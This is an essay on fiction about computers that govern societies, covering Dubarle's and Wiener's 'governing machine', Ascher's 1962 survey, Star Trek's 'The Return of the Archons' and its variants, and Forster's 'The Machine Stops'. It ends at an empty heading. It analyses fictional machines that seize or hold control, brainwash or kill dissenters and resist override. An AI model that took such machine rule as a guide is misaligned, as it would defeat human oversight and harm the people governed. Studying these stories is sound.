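# Fiction about computers that govern human societies, and what it says about automated authority

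## Stories in which a machine governs people

Machine rule is government in which a machine makes binding decisions for a whole society. So far it exists only in fiction. Novelists, and later screenwriters and game designers, have imagined it since the early twentieth century, mostly as a disaster but sometimes as an improvement on existing governments. The ruling machine is the computer or network that holds authority in such a story.

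Stories about machines that rule differ from stories about robots that rebel. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", is about artificial workers who turn on their makers, and many later stories followed it. The cultural historian H. Bruce Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, found two rather contradictory pictures of thinking machines in the 1940s and 1950s: crowds of individual robots, each with a brain that fits in a skull, and a single immense installation of panels, switches and vacuum tubes. The installation is usually the one that governs, but there are exceptions. The title character of Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934) is a robot who creates a dictatorship, while HAL, the spaceship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew but doesn't govern anyone. Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is harder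 to classify, because its merged military supercomputer has total power over people but no society left to govern. It has wiped out the human race except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

The machine's authority varies widely from story to story. An *adviser* recommends, and people decide. In Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" (1956), the computer SAM helps an American president with routine business and crucial decisions, according to the mathematician Marcia Ascher's *Fictional Computers And Their Themes* (1962). SAM also chooses the president by examination, so it is more than an adviser, and stories often mix these degrees of authority. An *administrator* carries out rules that people set. In Robert W. Wells's "Alicia Marches on Washington" (1961), a woman trying to return $86.16 that the tax authority refunded to her by mistake finally reaches the "boss", which turns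 out to be a computer. A machine needs no more authority than an administrator for a system to be an algocracy, a word the philosopher John Danaher adopted for systems in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. A *sovereign*, such as the global machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), makes decisions that nobody can overrule.

The *directive* is the standing goal or order that the makers gave the machine. In Walter M. Miller Jr.'s "Dumb Waiter" (1952), a computer system runs most of a city's routine tasks. Three years after war emptied the city, the system is still running it and getting in the way of people who want to come home. The order to run the city made sense when people lived there. An *override* is a working way for people to reverse the machine's decision, change its directive or switch it off. In 1961 an editorial writer at the *Ithaca Journal*,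 a local newspaper in New York State, reassured anyone nervous about computers that "one can always pull out the plug", but much of the fiction is about whether people really can.

### From Erewhon to the first computers

Franklin starts the history of fictional computers in 1726, with the word-shuffling engine in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*. Its inventor promises that it will let "the most ignorant Person" write books on politics and law, among other subjects. Swift was mocking inventors. The fear that machines might come to rule people arrived with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a philosopher suggests that machines could evolve, become conscious, enslave mankind and replace it. The Erewhonians take the argument seriously enough to destroy their machinery, a crude form of override, before anything has gone wrong.

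Seven years later, the American writer Edward Page Mitchell came close to depicting machine rule in "The Ablest Man in the World" (1879). An idiot becomes a genius and runs the Russian empire after someone puts a calculating engine in his head, one better than anything the real inventor Charles Babbage had designed. The machine governs, but only because people take it for a man.

In the pulp magazines of the 1920s and 1930s, artificial brains tended to go mad and turn on their creators, according to *Computers*, an entry by Brian Stableford and David Langford in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Their examples are Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926) and Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" (1930). In Hamilton's story, a scientist builds a metal brain and makes it conscious with "T-waves". While he is away, it starts making brainless metal giants, three hundred feet high, to conquer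 the world. The brain is gone before the conquest happens, so Hamilton never had to think about how it would govern. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), by contrast, the machine means well.

When ENIAC, an American electronic calculator that filled a large room, was unveiled in 1946, writers assumed that future computers would resemble it. As late as 1959, John Wyndham imagined a 2044 in which programs still came on packs of punched cards. Murray Leinster guessed right in "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), which put a networked computer with a screen and keyboard in every home. Most other writers imagined colossal machines, and Franklin notes that some of these concentrated the computing of a whole society in one central intelligence. Such machines suited stories about government because, in the 1940s, generally only a state, an army or a very large institution could afford a computer the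 size of a building.

### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* reviewed *Cybernetics*, a difficult American book in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987), was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. *La machine à gouverner*, by the French scholar Mathieu Triclot (2010), dates the book to 22 October and counts the review among the first in the general press anywhere. *Time* had published its own review a day earlier. Its reviewer wrote "calculator" throughout because a "computer" was still a person, as History of Information's *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics", the First Widely Distributed Book on Electronic Computing* points out. Triclot notes that almost no true computers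 existed at the time, and certainly none in France.

*Règne machinal* (2021), by the Grenoble activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the French text. In it, Dubarle works up to machine government in steps, starting with the big American calculators, which could work out a shell's trajectory in thirty seconds when a skilled person needed at least two days. He then lists other machines that existed or seemed near: a reader for the blind, an automatic bibliography, the predictor that aims anti-aircraft guns, a machine to run a postal cheque office, and a chess player. All of them gather data, work on a set problem and deliver a solution, and some also carry it out. Dubarle then asks why machines should not do the same for the economy or public opinion.

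The governing machine (*machine à gouverner*) would first collect information, for example on production and markets. It would then work out how the situation was most likely to develop, given the average psychology of the population and the measures open to the authorities. (The English version that Wiener later printed wrongly renders these measures as measurable quantities, which removes the policy choices from the calculation.) Dubarle then asked whether the machine might cover every political decision, whether in a world of many states or under a single world government. Facts about people are only ever probable, so the machine would have to reason in probabilities. He thought this was only a complication. The anti-aircraft predictor already forecast the path of a pilot who knew he was being shot at, and the possibility of a chess machine showed that a machine could choose a good move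 as well as forecast one.

For the last step, Dubarle borrowed John von Neumann's game theory, the mathematics of how to choose well when your result depends on what other people choose. He described government as a game with loose rules and quite a few leading players. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of the game, and the only one coordinating all the partial decisions. It could then make any other player choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, simply by playing well and without outside violence. Dubarle added that this gave admirers of *le meilleur des mondes*, the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, plenty to dream about.

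After building up the idea of a governing machine, Dubarle explained why it wouldn't work any time soon. One problem was the volume of information, but a deeper one was that predictions about people don't stay true. The rules of the human game are incomplete and change as it goes on, partly because the players react to each result. The Gallup poll's failure to predict President Truman's re-election had just shown this. Dubarle could see only two ways to make the predictions stable. Either most players stay unaware of what is going on, while informed players exploit them and perhaps organise a way to paralyse their awareness, or people willingly leave decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges.

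The best part of the article is his fear that a government that wanted the machine to work would have to make people predictable first. This fear doesn't depend on the machine being brilliant. He foresaw a world state in which deliberate injustice might be the only possible basis for the "statistical happiness of the masses". Compared with that state, he thought, Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful state of seventeenth-century philosophy, was a pleasant joke. He advised the teams creating cybernetics to hire some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

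### Wiener's answer

Wiener thought the review very penetrating and quoted several paragraphs of it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book on cybernetics for general readers. In the revised text of 1954, he replies that the governing machine is "far too crude and imperfect" to take control by itself. He sees the real danger in "a human being or a block of human beings" using such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also warns that leaders might govern without the machine, using political techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them.

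Wiener and Dubarle nearly agree on the machine's weakness, which is that people would have to change before it could rule them. Wiener held that it could not yet take account of the huge range of things people might do, and that it could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had almost vanished. Dubarle had said that the masses would have to be unaware or obedient.

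Wiener went further than Dubarle. He wrote that a sort of governing machine was already running on both sides of the Cold War. It was a mechanical technique taken from game theory and used by a machine-like group of men who made policy, rather than a single device that made policy itself. This widens the subject to include bureaus, armies and corporations, which count as machines made of flesh and blood. It also let Wiener draw on Butler, who, as Wiener read him, had imagined machines that cannot act for themselves conquering mankind by using men as their organs.

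Near the end of the reply, Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", meaning a grasp of what their purposes ought to be. He illustrated the problem with two old tales. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener likened this to a decision-making machine that cannot learn and does literally what it was told. In the other tale, a fisherman lets an angry djinnee out of a bottle. Wiener compared the djinnee to a machine that can learn, which is "in no way" bound to make decisions that its makers would have made or would accept. He warned that anyone who hands a machine the responsibility for a decision will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

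These passages are not entirely consistent. The claim that the machine is too crude to take over was about the machines of the early 1950s, and Wiener hedged it with "so far" and "yet". The warning about learning machines has no such limit, and neither does the point about people using machines against other people, which holds however capable the machine is.

Dubarle soon became less alarmed. In September 1950, he assured readers of the magazine *Esprit* that the means for a scientifically efficient government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. The magazine's editor, Albert Béguin, continued to warn of the political danger. Triclot reads Dubarle's original review as more than a warning, because imagining a machine that governs was also a way to work out what information-processing machines might be for, at a time when very few people had seen one. In France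 the answer came easily because the country's leading designer of calculators, Louis Couffignal, was modelling his machine on the organisation of an office. His project failed and ended in 1952.

### What the stories were worried about in 1962

Ascher, who taught mathematics at Ithaca College, published her survey in December 1962 in *Computers and Automation*, a magazine for people who worked with computers. Its bibliography includes twenty-eight works of fiction, which she sorted by theme. In one group, which includes *Erewhon* and "The Metal Giants", machines dominate mankind. In another, mankind destroys itself by misusing technology. She judged that these two pessimistic groups were not the majority, and wrote that the main emphasis was a continual reminder that "ultimate responsibility for creativeness and decisions belongs not to computers but to man".

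Her examples show several kinds of responsibility. People have to choose what the machine is for. In Arthur C. Clarke's "The Pacifist" (1957), a designer adds a circuit that makes the computer solve problems in pure mathematics but answer military ones with insults. In Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" (1953), the computer maintains a totalitarian government until its chief programmer starts a revolution by blaming rebel acts on a man who exists only in the records. People also have to be careful what they tell the machine. Anton Lee Baker's "They've Been Working on . . ." (1958) is about the chaos on a railway after someone leaves a minor detail out of the program. Finally, people have to keep thinking. In "2066: Election Day", the outgoing president tells his successor that SAM could hold the country together, but that there would be no new ideas and no growth. He is describing stagnation, the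 loss of invention, skill and change in a society whose needs are met for it. In the same story, a small group of men really choose the president, because they know exactly how SAM works and how to fool it.

Ascher disputed the common claim that the computer only gathers and analyses information while a human being makes the decision. She concluded that the human decision may be "merely a last obvious step", because whoever wrote the program, chose the questions and settled which facts were relevant had already done most of the deciding. An adviser can in this way come close to ruling without any change in anyone's official powers.

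Her finding about the stories rests on limited evidence. She gave no counts, so "majority" is an impression. At least six of the twenty-eight works had appeared in *Computers and Automation*, whose readers had reasons to like stories in which the operator is in charge. She also left out robots.

Ascher's finding seems to conflict with a later judgement in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, where Stableford and Langford write that revolutions against a mechanical mind that rules society more or less benignly "have long been commonplace". They give three examples: Francis G. Rayer's *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* (1951), Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970). The first two were in print when Ascher wrote, but neither is in her bibliography. The third came later, as did D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), and Franklin places the great run of stories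 about computer catastrophes in the 1960s. The difference is therefore partly due to which books were considered. It also reflects scope, since Ascher was describing computer stories of every kind, including ones about chess, advertising and courtship, while the encyclopedia entry describes a single plot, which can be common without being typical of computer stories. The machines in that plot govern more or less benignly, whereas Hamilton's mad brain never got the chance to govern.

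### The main works by date

- 1872: Samuel Butler, *Erewhon* (novel)
- 1909: E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" (novella)
- 1926: Edmond Hamilton, "The Metal Giants" (story)
- 1930: Miles J. Breuer, "Paradise and Iron" (magazine novel)
- 1935: John W. Campbell, as Don A. Stuart, "The Machine" (story)
- 1947: Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (story)
- 1950: Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" (story)
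- 1951: Francis G. Rayer, *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* (novel)
- 1952: Kurt Vonnegut, *Player Piano* (novel)
- 1960: Philip K. Dick, *Vulcan's Hammer* (novel)
- 1966: D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (novel; film 1970)
- 1967: *Star Trek*, "The Return of the Archons" (television episode)
- 1970: Ira Levin, *This Perfect Day* (novel)
- 1984: *Paranoia* (role-playing game)
- 2016: Neal Shusterman, *Scythe* (novel)
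- 2025: Ray Nayler, *Where the Axe Is Buried* (novel)

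## "The Return of the Archons" and the plot that many stories share

NBC broadcast "The Return of the Archons", an episode of the American television series *Star Trek*, on 9 February 1967. Rayer and Dick had already published novels in which people overthrow a fairly benign ruling machine, but the episode is a good example of the plot because it tells the whole story in fifty minutes and its hero argues against the machine directly to it. Boris Sobelman wrote the script from a story by Gene Roddenberry, the creator of the series. According to a Lutterworth Press book on religion in *Star Trek*, Roddenberry once named it among his ten favourite episodes.

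### What happens on Beta III

Six thousand years before the episode, war was tearing apart the planet Beta III. A leader called Landru ended the war by taking his people back to a simpler life with simpler technology. He also programmed a computer with everything he knew, and it has kept the peace since his death. When the starship *Enterprise* arrives, the Betans live much as Americans did in the nineteenth century. The old technology survives only in hiding places. In one of them, Reger, a member of a small resistance, keeps a lighting panel from before Landru's time.

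Landru joins people's minds into what the Betans call the Body. Its members look vacantly contented, greet each other with set phrases and obey telepathic commands. In one scene, everyone on a street stops, picks up rocks and sticks, and advances on the visitors. Robed officers called Lawgivers kill anyone who is "not of the Body" or take them away to be brainwashed by a machine, a process the Betans call absorption. The Lawgivers' staffs turn out to be hollow tubes with no mechanism. When the ship's captain, James Kirk, refuses to go with them, they stop and consult Landru, because no one has disobeyed them before.

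The one break in this peace is the Festival, when the Betans riot, smash things and assault each other from six in the evening until six the next morning, then go back to strolling about. In Reactor's *The Return of the Archons*, reviewer Eugene Myers notes that the script heavily implies rape. Nobody on screen explains what the Festival is for. The official synopsis in TrekCore's *The Return of the Archons* calls it the society's only outlet from Landru's hold, and the blog Reflections on Film and Television (2022) describes it as a chance to act fully human. The blog's description is generous, since the Betans lose and regain control on a schedule.

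Kirk has come to find out what happened to the *Archon*, a starship that vanished a century earlier. Landru pulled it down, and is now attacking the *Enterprise* with heat beams that will cause it to fall out of orbit in twelve hours. A projected image of Landru, who looks like a man, tells the landing party that they have brought an infection to a world with "No war, no disease, no crime." The image ignores Kirk's replies. Spock, the first officer, concludes from the society's lifeless order that a computer is running it. Marplon, a resistance member who operates the absorption machine, spares Kirk and Spock and takes them to the hall where priests commune with Landru. Kirk and Spock shoot through the wall and find the computer behind it.

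They then persuade the computer that it is harming the Body, and it destroys itself, crying out to the dead Landru for help. The *Enterprise* leaves a team of advisers behind, including the ship's sociologist, Lindstrom. He soon reports that life there "may not be paradise, but it's certainly human," with half a dozen domestic quarrels and two real fights.

### The common plot

Many stories about machine rule go through the same steps, although few include all of them:

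1. A crisis, usually a war, convinces people that they can't govern themselves.
2. Someone who means well builds a machine and gives it the authority to end the crisis.
3. The machine succeeds, and the peace or plenty is real.
4. The founder dies, and the machine goes on following its directive with nobody left who can change it.
5. The peace turns out to have a cost that people inside the system can't see or don't dare to mention.
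6. An outsider arrives, or an insider rebels, and recognises the cost.
7. The outsider or rebel destroys the machine.
8. The story ends soon afterwards, with the people free and rather lost.

The machine has to succeed, because if the peace were a sham, there would be nothing to argue about.

Most of the argument depends on the hidden harm, and writers can make that harm as severe as they like. Sobelman and Roddenberry made it the loss of everyone's mind, so the choice is easy. A machine that prevented wars and left people's minds alone would have been much harder to argue against.

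The short aftermath is the plot's weakest point. Landru built his computer to stop a war, so whether anyone should remove it depends a good deal on whether the war would start again, and the episode ends before viewers can find out.

### Does Kirk's argument work?

Kirk argues in a hurry, with help from Spock, and his case comes out in pieces. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Landru's directive is to secure the good of the Body and to destroy evil, meaning whatever harms the Body.
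2. The Body cannot live without creativity.
3. There is no creativity without freedom of choice.
4. Landru takes away people's freedom of choice.
5. So Landru is killing the Body, and Landru is the evil.
6. So Landru must destroy itself.

Landru clearly takes away freedom of choice, and creativity plausibly needs some, but the claim that the Body will die without creativity is doubtful. When Kirk asks what the good is, the computer answers with peace, order and tranquility, not creativity. When he asks what it has done for the full potential of each individual, it replies that it has no programming in that area. This answer is honest and should have ended the discussion. The computer also says that the Body lives but "I reserve creativity to me". Spock retorts that in that case the Body dies, even though it has lasted six thousand years.

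Kirk and Spock use "life" in two senses. One is survival, which Landru provides, and the other is a life worth having, which it arguably doesn't. Creativity may well be necessary for a life worth having, but the directive, as the computer understands it, only covers survival in good order. There is also some evidence that the Betans are more creative than Kirk thinks. The first landing party gave itself away by wearing outdated clothes, and a reader commenting on a later review asked how fashions could have changed in a society with no creativity.

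Kirk has a better argument in his remark to the computer that the original Landru gave it his knowledge but could not give it his wisdom. Landru presumably wanted peace because he cared about people, and the computer keeps the peace without regard for that reason. Wiener made much the same complaint about know-how without "know-what". On this view, the directive is what Landru meant, which could include creativity even if he never programmed it in. But Kirk knows almost nothing about what Landru meant. Landru took away his planet's technology to stop a war, so he may have thought that creativity was the problem.

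Even if the computer is harming the Body, it could stop absorbing people, call off the Festival and carry on with anything useful it does, rather than blow itself up. Keith DeCandido, in Reactor's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015), asks who now controls the infrastructure, the food production and the sewage. A machine devoted to the good of the Body should have considered that too. The script's only explanation is that Landru has a rule to destroy evil and no rule for correcting a mistake, so once it classes itself as evil, it treats itself as it treats other people's disobedience.

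DeCandido calls the argument specious and sees no reason it should make a computer explode. He is right about the logic, but the machine's brittleness is at least consistent, because the Lawgivers also had no procedure for the first person who refused to obey.

Even though Landru is a tyrant, Kirk can persuade it because the computer is sincere and puts its directive ahead of its own power or survival, much like a loyal official with terrible orders. A human dictator accused of being his people's enemy would probably have had Kirk killed.

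This also means that Beta III always had a kind of override, since anyone who could convince the machine that it was breaking its directive could switch it off. The founder doesn't seem to have intended this, and hardly any Betan was in a position to try it, because Landru absorbed people who argued. The override is also unsafe, because if one bad argument can make the machine destroy itself, another could make it do something worse. A reader of the earlier Reactor review compared Kirk to a line of malicious text that makes a database delete its own contents. Few later writers made it so easy for their heroes, and the slightly earlier Colossus, in Jones's novel, doesn't give up power because someone objects.

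### Three variations

*Star Trek* used this plot repeatedly. An article from the Center for Inquiry (1992), an American secularist organisation, counted one society controlled by a supercomputer in each of the three seasons. That fits "The Return of the Archons", "The Apple" (13 October 1967) and "For the World Is Hollow and I Have Touched the Sky" (8 November 1968). "A Taste of Armageddon" (23 February 1967) shares much of the plot, though nobody in it worships a machine. It was broadcast two weeks after "The Return of the Archons", and the production team reused the Landru computer prop for it with slight alterations.

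| Step | "The Apple" | "For the World Is Hollow" | "A Taste of Armageddon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | None on record | A dying sun | War between two planets |
| Founding | Unknown | Ancestors build a ship and put the Oracle in charge | Both planets agree to fight by computer |
| Real benefit | Health, good weather, almost no work | Survival for ten thousand years | Cities and culture survive five centuries of war |
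| Outdated directive | Vaal goes on keeping its people like children | The Oracle goes on hiding the truth about the ship | The computers go on fighting the war |
| Cost | No love, no children, no change | Ignorance, and pain or death for doubters | Mass killing in disintegration chambers |
| Outsider or rebel | The *Enterprise* crew | The *Enterprise* crew, after one old man's discovery | The *Enterprise* crew |
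| Destruction | Hunger and gunfire | Kirk and Spock disable the Oracle but save the ship | Kirk destroys the war computer |
| Aftermath | A promise that normal life will be good | The voyage continues | Peace talks, or real war |

"The Apple" never explains who built Vaal, the machine under the surface of the planet Gamma Trianguli VI, or what problem it was supposed to solve, so viewers can judge it only by how people live now. They live rather well. Their chief, Akuta, explains that Vaal makes the sun shine and the rain fall, as DeCandido recounts in the entry on "The Apple" in *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015). Vaal has also forbidden intimacy, and the people have no children because nobody dies and "replacements" aren't necessary.

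Vaal and the villagers on this planet depend on each other, since the villagers have to feed Vaal an explosive mineral. Kirk can therefore defeat it without a clever argument, by keeping the villagers from feeding it and having the *Enterprise* fire on it until its power runs out.

Spock and the ship's doctor, Leonard McCoy, have a debate that no one has on Beta III. McCoy thinks people have a right to conditions in which they can grow. Spock answers that they also have a right to choose a system that seems to work for them. Neither point quite fits, because the villagers chose neither to have Vaal nor to lose it. Kirk replaces the machine's paternalism (limiting people's choices for their own good) with a brief act of his own. In a 2009 review for *The A.V. Club*, Zack Handlen complained that the writers hardly face the likelihood that Kirk has made the villagers' lives much worse.

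*Religion in Star Trek*, on the fan site Ex Astris Scientia, credits "The Apple" with the definite view that progress is possible only in a self-determining culture. It says most of the other episodes about false gods offer little more than relief that the god has gone. This judgment is unfair to "The Return of the Archons", in which Kirk says nearly the same thing about freedom and creativity.

The people in "For the World Is Hollow" live inside a ship disguised as an asteroid, which their ancestors launched before their sun exploded. A computer called the Oracle keeps them believing that they live on a planet and punishes doubters through a device under the skin. It kills an old man who has climbed to the edge of the world and touched the sky.

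Unlike Landru, the Oracle is also failing at its job. The ship has drifted off course and will hit an inhabited planet in a little over a year, so Kirk has a reason to interfere that is unrelated to creativity. He and Spock disable the Oracle, correct the course and let the ship continue to the new home its builders chose. They end the machine's rule but keep its directive. Of the four endings, this is the most sensible and does the most to make Landru's explosion look wasteful.

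"A Taste of Armageddon" departs furthest from the plot, because its machine doesn't rule. Sarantakes (2005), in *Cold War Pop Culture and the Image of U.S. Foreign Policy*, describes how two planets, Eminiar VII and Vendikar, have fought a war by computer simulation for five hundred years. The computer works out who would have died in each attack, and those people report to disintegration chambers. A human council governs Eminiar and defends the arrangement. The computer only administers it, causing a great many deaths without deciding to kill anyone.

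The killing is also done openly, since everyone knows what the chambers are for. Kirk objects that the system has made war "neat and painless", so nobody has a reason to stop. He destroys the computer to bring back the horrors of war and frighten both sides into making peace, whereas on Beta III he gave up an existing peace to get rid of a machine. He gambles with other people's lives both times, though on Eminiar he at least tells them that he is doing so.

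### The exception to the Prime Directive

Kirk's actions go against the Prime Directive, which the series first mentions in "The Return of the Archons". The rule forbids Starfleet officers like him to interfere in the development of other societies. Sarantakes credits the basic idea to the producer Gene Coon and calls it anti-colonial. When Spock brings up the directive, Kirk settles the matter by answering that it refers to "a living, growing culture".

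This makes some sense, because a rule that protects a society's natural development may have nothing to protect where a machine has stopped that development. But the captain who decides whether the culture is alive is also the person who wants to interfere, and his ship is about to burn up. He uses the idea that a society without creativity is dead both as permission to act against Landru and as proof that Landru is evil, so if the idea is wrong, he has neither.

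Kirk could have claimed self-defence, since Landru had attacked his ship and brainwashed members of his crew. That would have justified stopping the attack and rescuing his people, but not leaving a team of advisers to reform the planet.

Eruditorum Press' *You Will Be Assimilated*, a critical essay on the episode, points out that Landru, like Starfleet, has a prime directive, the good of the Body, and that the script sets the two directives side by side. On that reading, Roddenberry was warning against blind obedience to any rule, including Starfleet's. Unlike Landru, Kirk can make an exception to his directive. This is a real advantage of human judgement, but his exception is convenient enough to show why people want fixed rules.

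The episode barely touches on what became of the Betans. Kirk advises the Lawgivers to get rid of their robes and look for other work. In a later novel by Dayton Ward and Kevin Dilmore, the second *Foundations* book, Starfleet engineers are sent to deal with the consequences.

*Star Trek* did not return to the planet on television until 2020, in "No Small Parts", an episode of the animated comedy *Star Trek: Lower Decks*. More than a century after Kirk's visit, the Betans are obeying Landru again. The visiting captain scolds them and threatens to defeat the computer with another paradox. The joke is about Starfleet's habit of overthrowing a god and leaving, and it works because the original writers never gave the Betans a reason to stop wanting what Landru offered. Neither the comedy nor Lindstrom's cheerful report, which came after one morning, proves anything about how freed people behave.

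### Cold War readings

Critics have mostly treated Landru as a stand-in for something human, such as a dictator, an ideology or a church. If they are right, it hardly matters that Landru is a computer, except in the ending. Landru is defeated when a visitor points out a contradiction in its principles, which probably wouldn't make a human dictator give up power.

Eric Greene (2016), in *The Prime Question*, argues that *Star Trek* "addressed a fractured, violent present" as well as imagining a happy future. He reads "The Return of the Archons" as the show's first attempt to address the issues of war and peace that Vietnam raised, and as a template for later episodes, including "A Taste of Armageddon" and "For the World Is Hollow". The Federation, the union of planets that Kirk serves, stands for individual freedom and progress and uses violence only in self-defence, while Beta III stands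 for state control, stagnation and aggression. Greene connects this contrast with the frontier myth, an American story in which a superior culture expands and brings its own idea of freedom to everyone else.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2021), in *Star Trek versus Imperialist Doctrine*, reads the same broadcast in the opposite way. He notes that it aired hours after American aircraft had bombed Haiphong harbour, and he sees the Prime Directive as the start of a liberal doctrine against imperialism. This describes the rule fairly, but Kirk sets the rule aside almost as soon as Spock mentions it, so Greene better describes what happens on screen.

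The episode probably has little to do with Vietnam. Franklin (1994), in *Star Trek in the Vietnam Era*, finds four episodes that relate directly to the war, and the earliest aired in April 1967, two months after this one. The premise also predates 1965, when the first openly acknowledged American combat divisions went to Vietnam. Christopher L. Bennett, who writes *Star Trek* novels, traced it in a comment on DeCandido's review to a paragraph called "The Perfect World" in Roddenberry's 1964 pitch for the series. This evidence doesn't weaken the connection to the frontier myth, which Americans had long before Vietnam.

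The production files that Sarantakes studied help to explain the contradiction, although he draws his case from other episodes. The makers of the series wanted to criticise American foreign policy, and Roddenberry signed a petition against the Vietnam War. But they also believed that every coherent society would eventually mature into one very like the modern United States. People who held both views could easily write a rule against interference and a hero who breaks it for the natives' benefit.

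The literary scholar M. Keith Booker equates Beta III with Stalinism and finds Kirk "at his most American", a man who values struggle against obstacles above everything. The last scene supports this reading of Kirk. When Spock remarks how often mankind has wished for a world as peaceful as Landru's, Kirk replies that mankind never got it: "Just lucky, I guess." Booker adds that the advisers trying to make the planet more human will really be making it more like the Federation.

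The case for reading the episode as being about Stalinism is weaker. The evidence listed by Eruditorum Press is that the Betans call each other "friend", ask no questions and purge outsiders as a disease. The same essay expresses doubt that Roddenberry could tell communism and Stalinism apart from authoritarianism in general. Landru also reversed his planet's technological progress, which doesn't fit Stalin, who built steelworks.

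Roddenberry seems to have objected to efficient dictatorship of any kind, which is closer to the subject of machine rule than Stalinism is. On 1 April 1967, less than two months after the broadcast, he wrote to Coon about another episode. He said that countries under fascism or military juntas might develop as efficiently as democracies, but that such a country "never exploits the full potential of most of its citizens" (quoted in Sarantakes). Kirk had made almost the same complaint to Landru.

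### Religious readings

The writer Michael Burstein criticised the episode as an attack on organised religion, which it presents as an enemy of freedom and creativity. Much on screen supports his reading, including robes, priests, a founder who speaks from beyond the grave and a prophecy that the Archons will return. The Center for Inquiry article says that stories of this kind are less about man against machine than about man against "religious totalitarianism". The computer is a creator god who meets every need in exchange for obedience and worship. Decent Films' *What does a starship need with God?* also calls the episode a pointed critique of religion, and adds that American attitudes at the time kept Roddenberry from going as far as he wanted.

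Other religious viewers don't feel attacked. The Lutterworth Press book describes the original series as tolerant of sincere faith, and cites a wedding that Kirk conducts "in accordance with our laws and our many beliefs". Michael Poteet, a Presbyterian minister, described Kirk to the online magazine Inverse as a reformer who objects to bad religions. Kirk's own words fit this reading, since he tells the computer that its maker could not give it a soul, which would be an odd complaint in a script meant to debunk religion.

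Michael Anthony Corey, a scholar of religion, praised the episode for showing that nobody could remove a vast number of moral evils without committing one enormous evil, the removal of free will. Theologians have long used a version of this argument to explain why God allows people to do wrong. If Corey is right, Landru resembles the god that sceptics demand, one who would prevent every crime, and Kirk explains at the climax why nobody should want such a god.

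## The warning that good care makes people helpless

Other writers took on a harder case than Landru by imagining machines that keep their promises and look after everyone well. They argued that the care itself harms people.

People mostly learn to do things because they have to, and they keep a skill only by using it. A machine that meets every need removes both the reason to learn and the chance to practise. Judgement is a skill too, so people who never decide anything important get worse at deciding. Even if no one does anything wrong, society stagnates, and after a few generations people can't look after themselves or tell whether the machine is looking after them properly.

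Better engineering might address the fear of a breakdown or a tyrant, but it doesn't answer this objection, because a more reliable machine would give people less practice at making decisions. The computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz, quoted in an essay from Aberystwyth University, wrote in 1977 that "atrophy of judgement is the price of abandoning decision-making prerogatives to computers".

### Forster's "The Machine Stops"

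In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, each alone in a small room with buttons for food, music, a bed and conversation. Vashti lectures on music to an audience she never meets. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, asks her to visit him in person. When she tries to leave, the tunnel outside her room fills her with "the terrors of direct experience", and she goes back in and tells him she is unwell. At once an apparatus drops from the ceiling, takes her temperature and cools her forehead, because Kuno has telegraphed her doctor.

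Vashti eventually makes the journey, and Kuno tells her that he climbed to the surface without permission. The Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that does repairs, dragged him back.

Over the following years the authorities abolish respirators, which people need to breathe outside. Hardly anyone minds, since advanced thinkers like Vashti already consider trips to the surface foolish and rather vulgar. People also begin to worship the Machine openly, and their holy book is the manual that tells them which button to press. Officially the Machine is still a human invention, but its worshippers are unlikely to study how it works.

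In Forster's story, the knowledge needed to repair the Machine disappears because the engineers who understood all of it died long ago. They left full instructions, but their successors each mastered only a part, and nobody knows how the parts fit together. Then small things go wrong. Vashti hears gasping noises in her music and complains to a committee, which promises to look into it. The noises go on until she stops minding them. People also get used to smelly bath water and mouldy artificial fruit. After the beds stop appearing, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending.

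Nobody can repair the Machine. The communication system fails all over the world while Vashti is giving a lecture, and she assumes that the friends who don't answer are asleep. The light and air fail later. Vashti fears that some fool will start the Machine again, but Kuno is sure that humanity has learned its lesson. They die together when an airship crashes into the city, and the only people left are the few who already live on the surface.

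The slow decline is the most convincing part, because people do lower their standards to match a bad service. Forster is less convincing when he suggests that comfort alone made everyone helpless, because his authorities also kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, on the theory that an athlete would be unhappy in a small room. Kuno also regains enough strength to climb out of the city just by exercising in secret. If he can recover that easily, most of his neighbours stay because they don't want to leave.

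Forster was answering H. G. Wells. According to the Aberystwyth University essay, his target was *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which well-meaning technocrats run an orderly world state and track every citizen through a universal record system. Forster later called his story a reaction to one of Wells's earlier "heavens", without saying which. He asked what the people of such a world would be like after several generations, and who would understand the system by then. He didn't dispute that such a world could work or that its managers would mean well.

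This was a little unfair to Wells, who had insisted that a modern utopia must keep changing and had given much the same warning himself. In *The Time Machine* (1895), the traveller meets the Eloi, small and childlike descendants of humanity, and guesses at first that perfect safety has made them feeble.

### Campbell's "The Machine"

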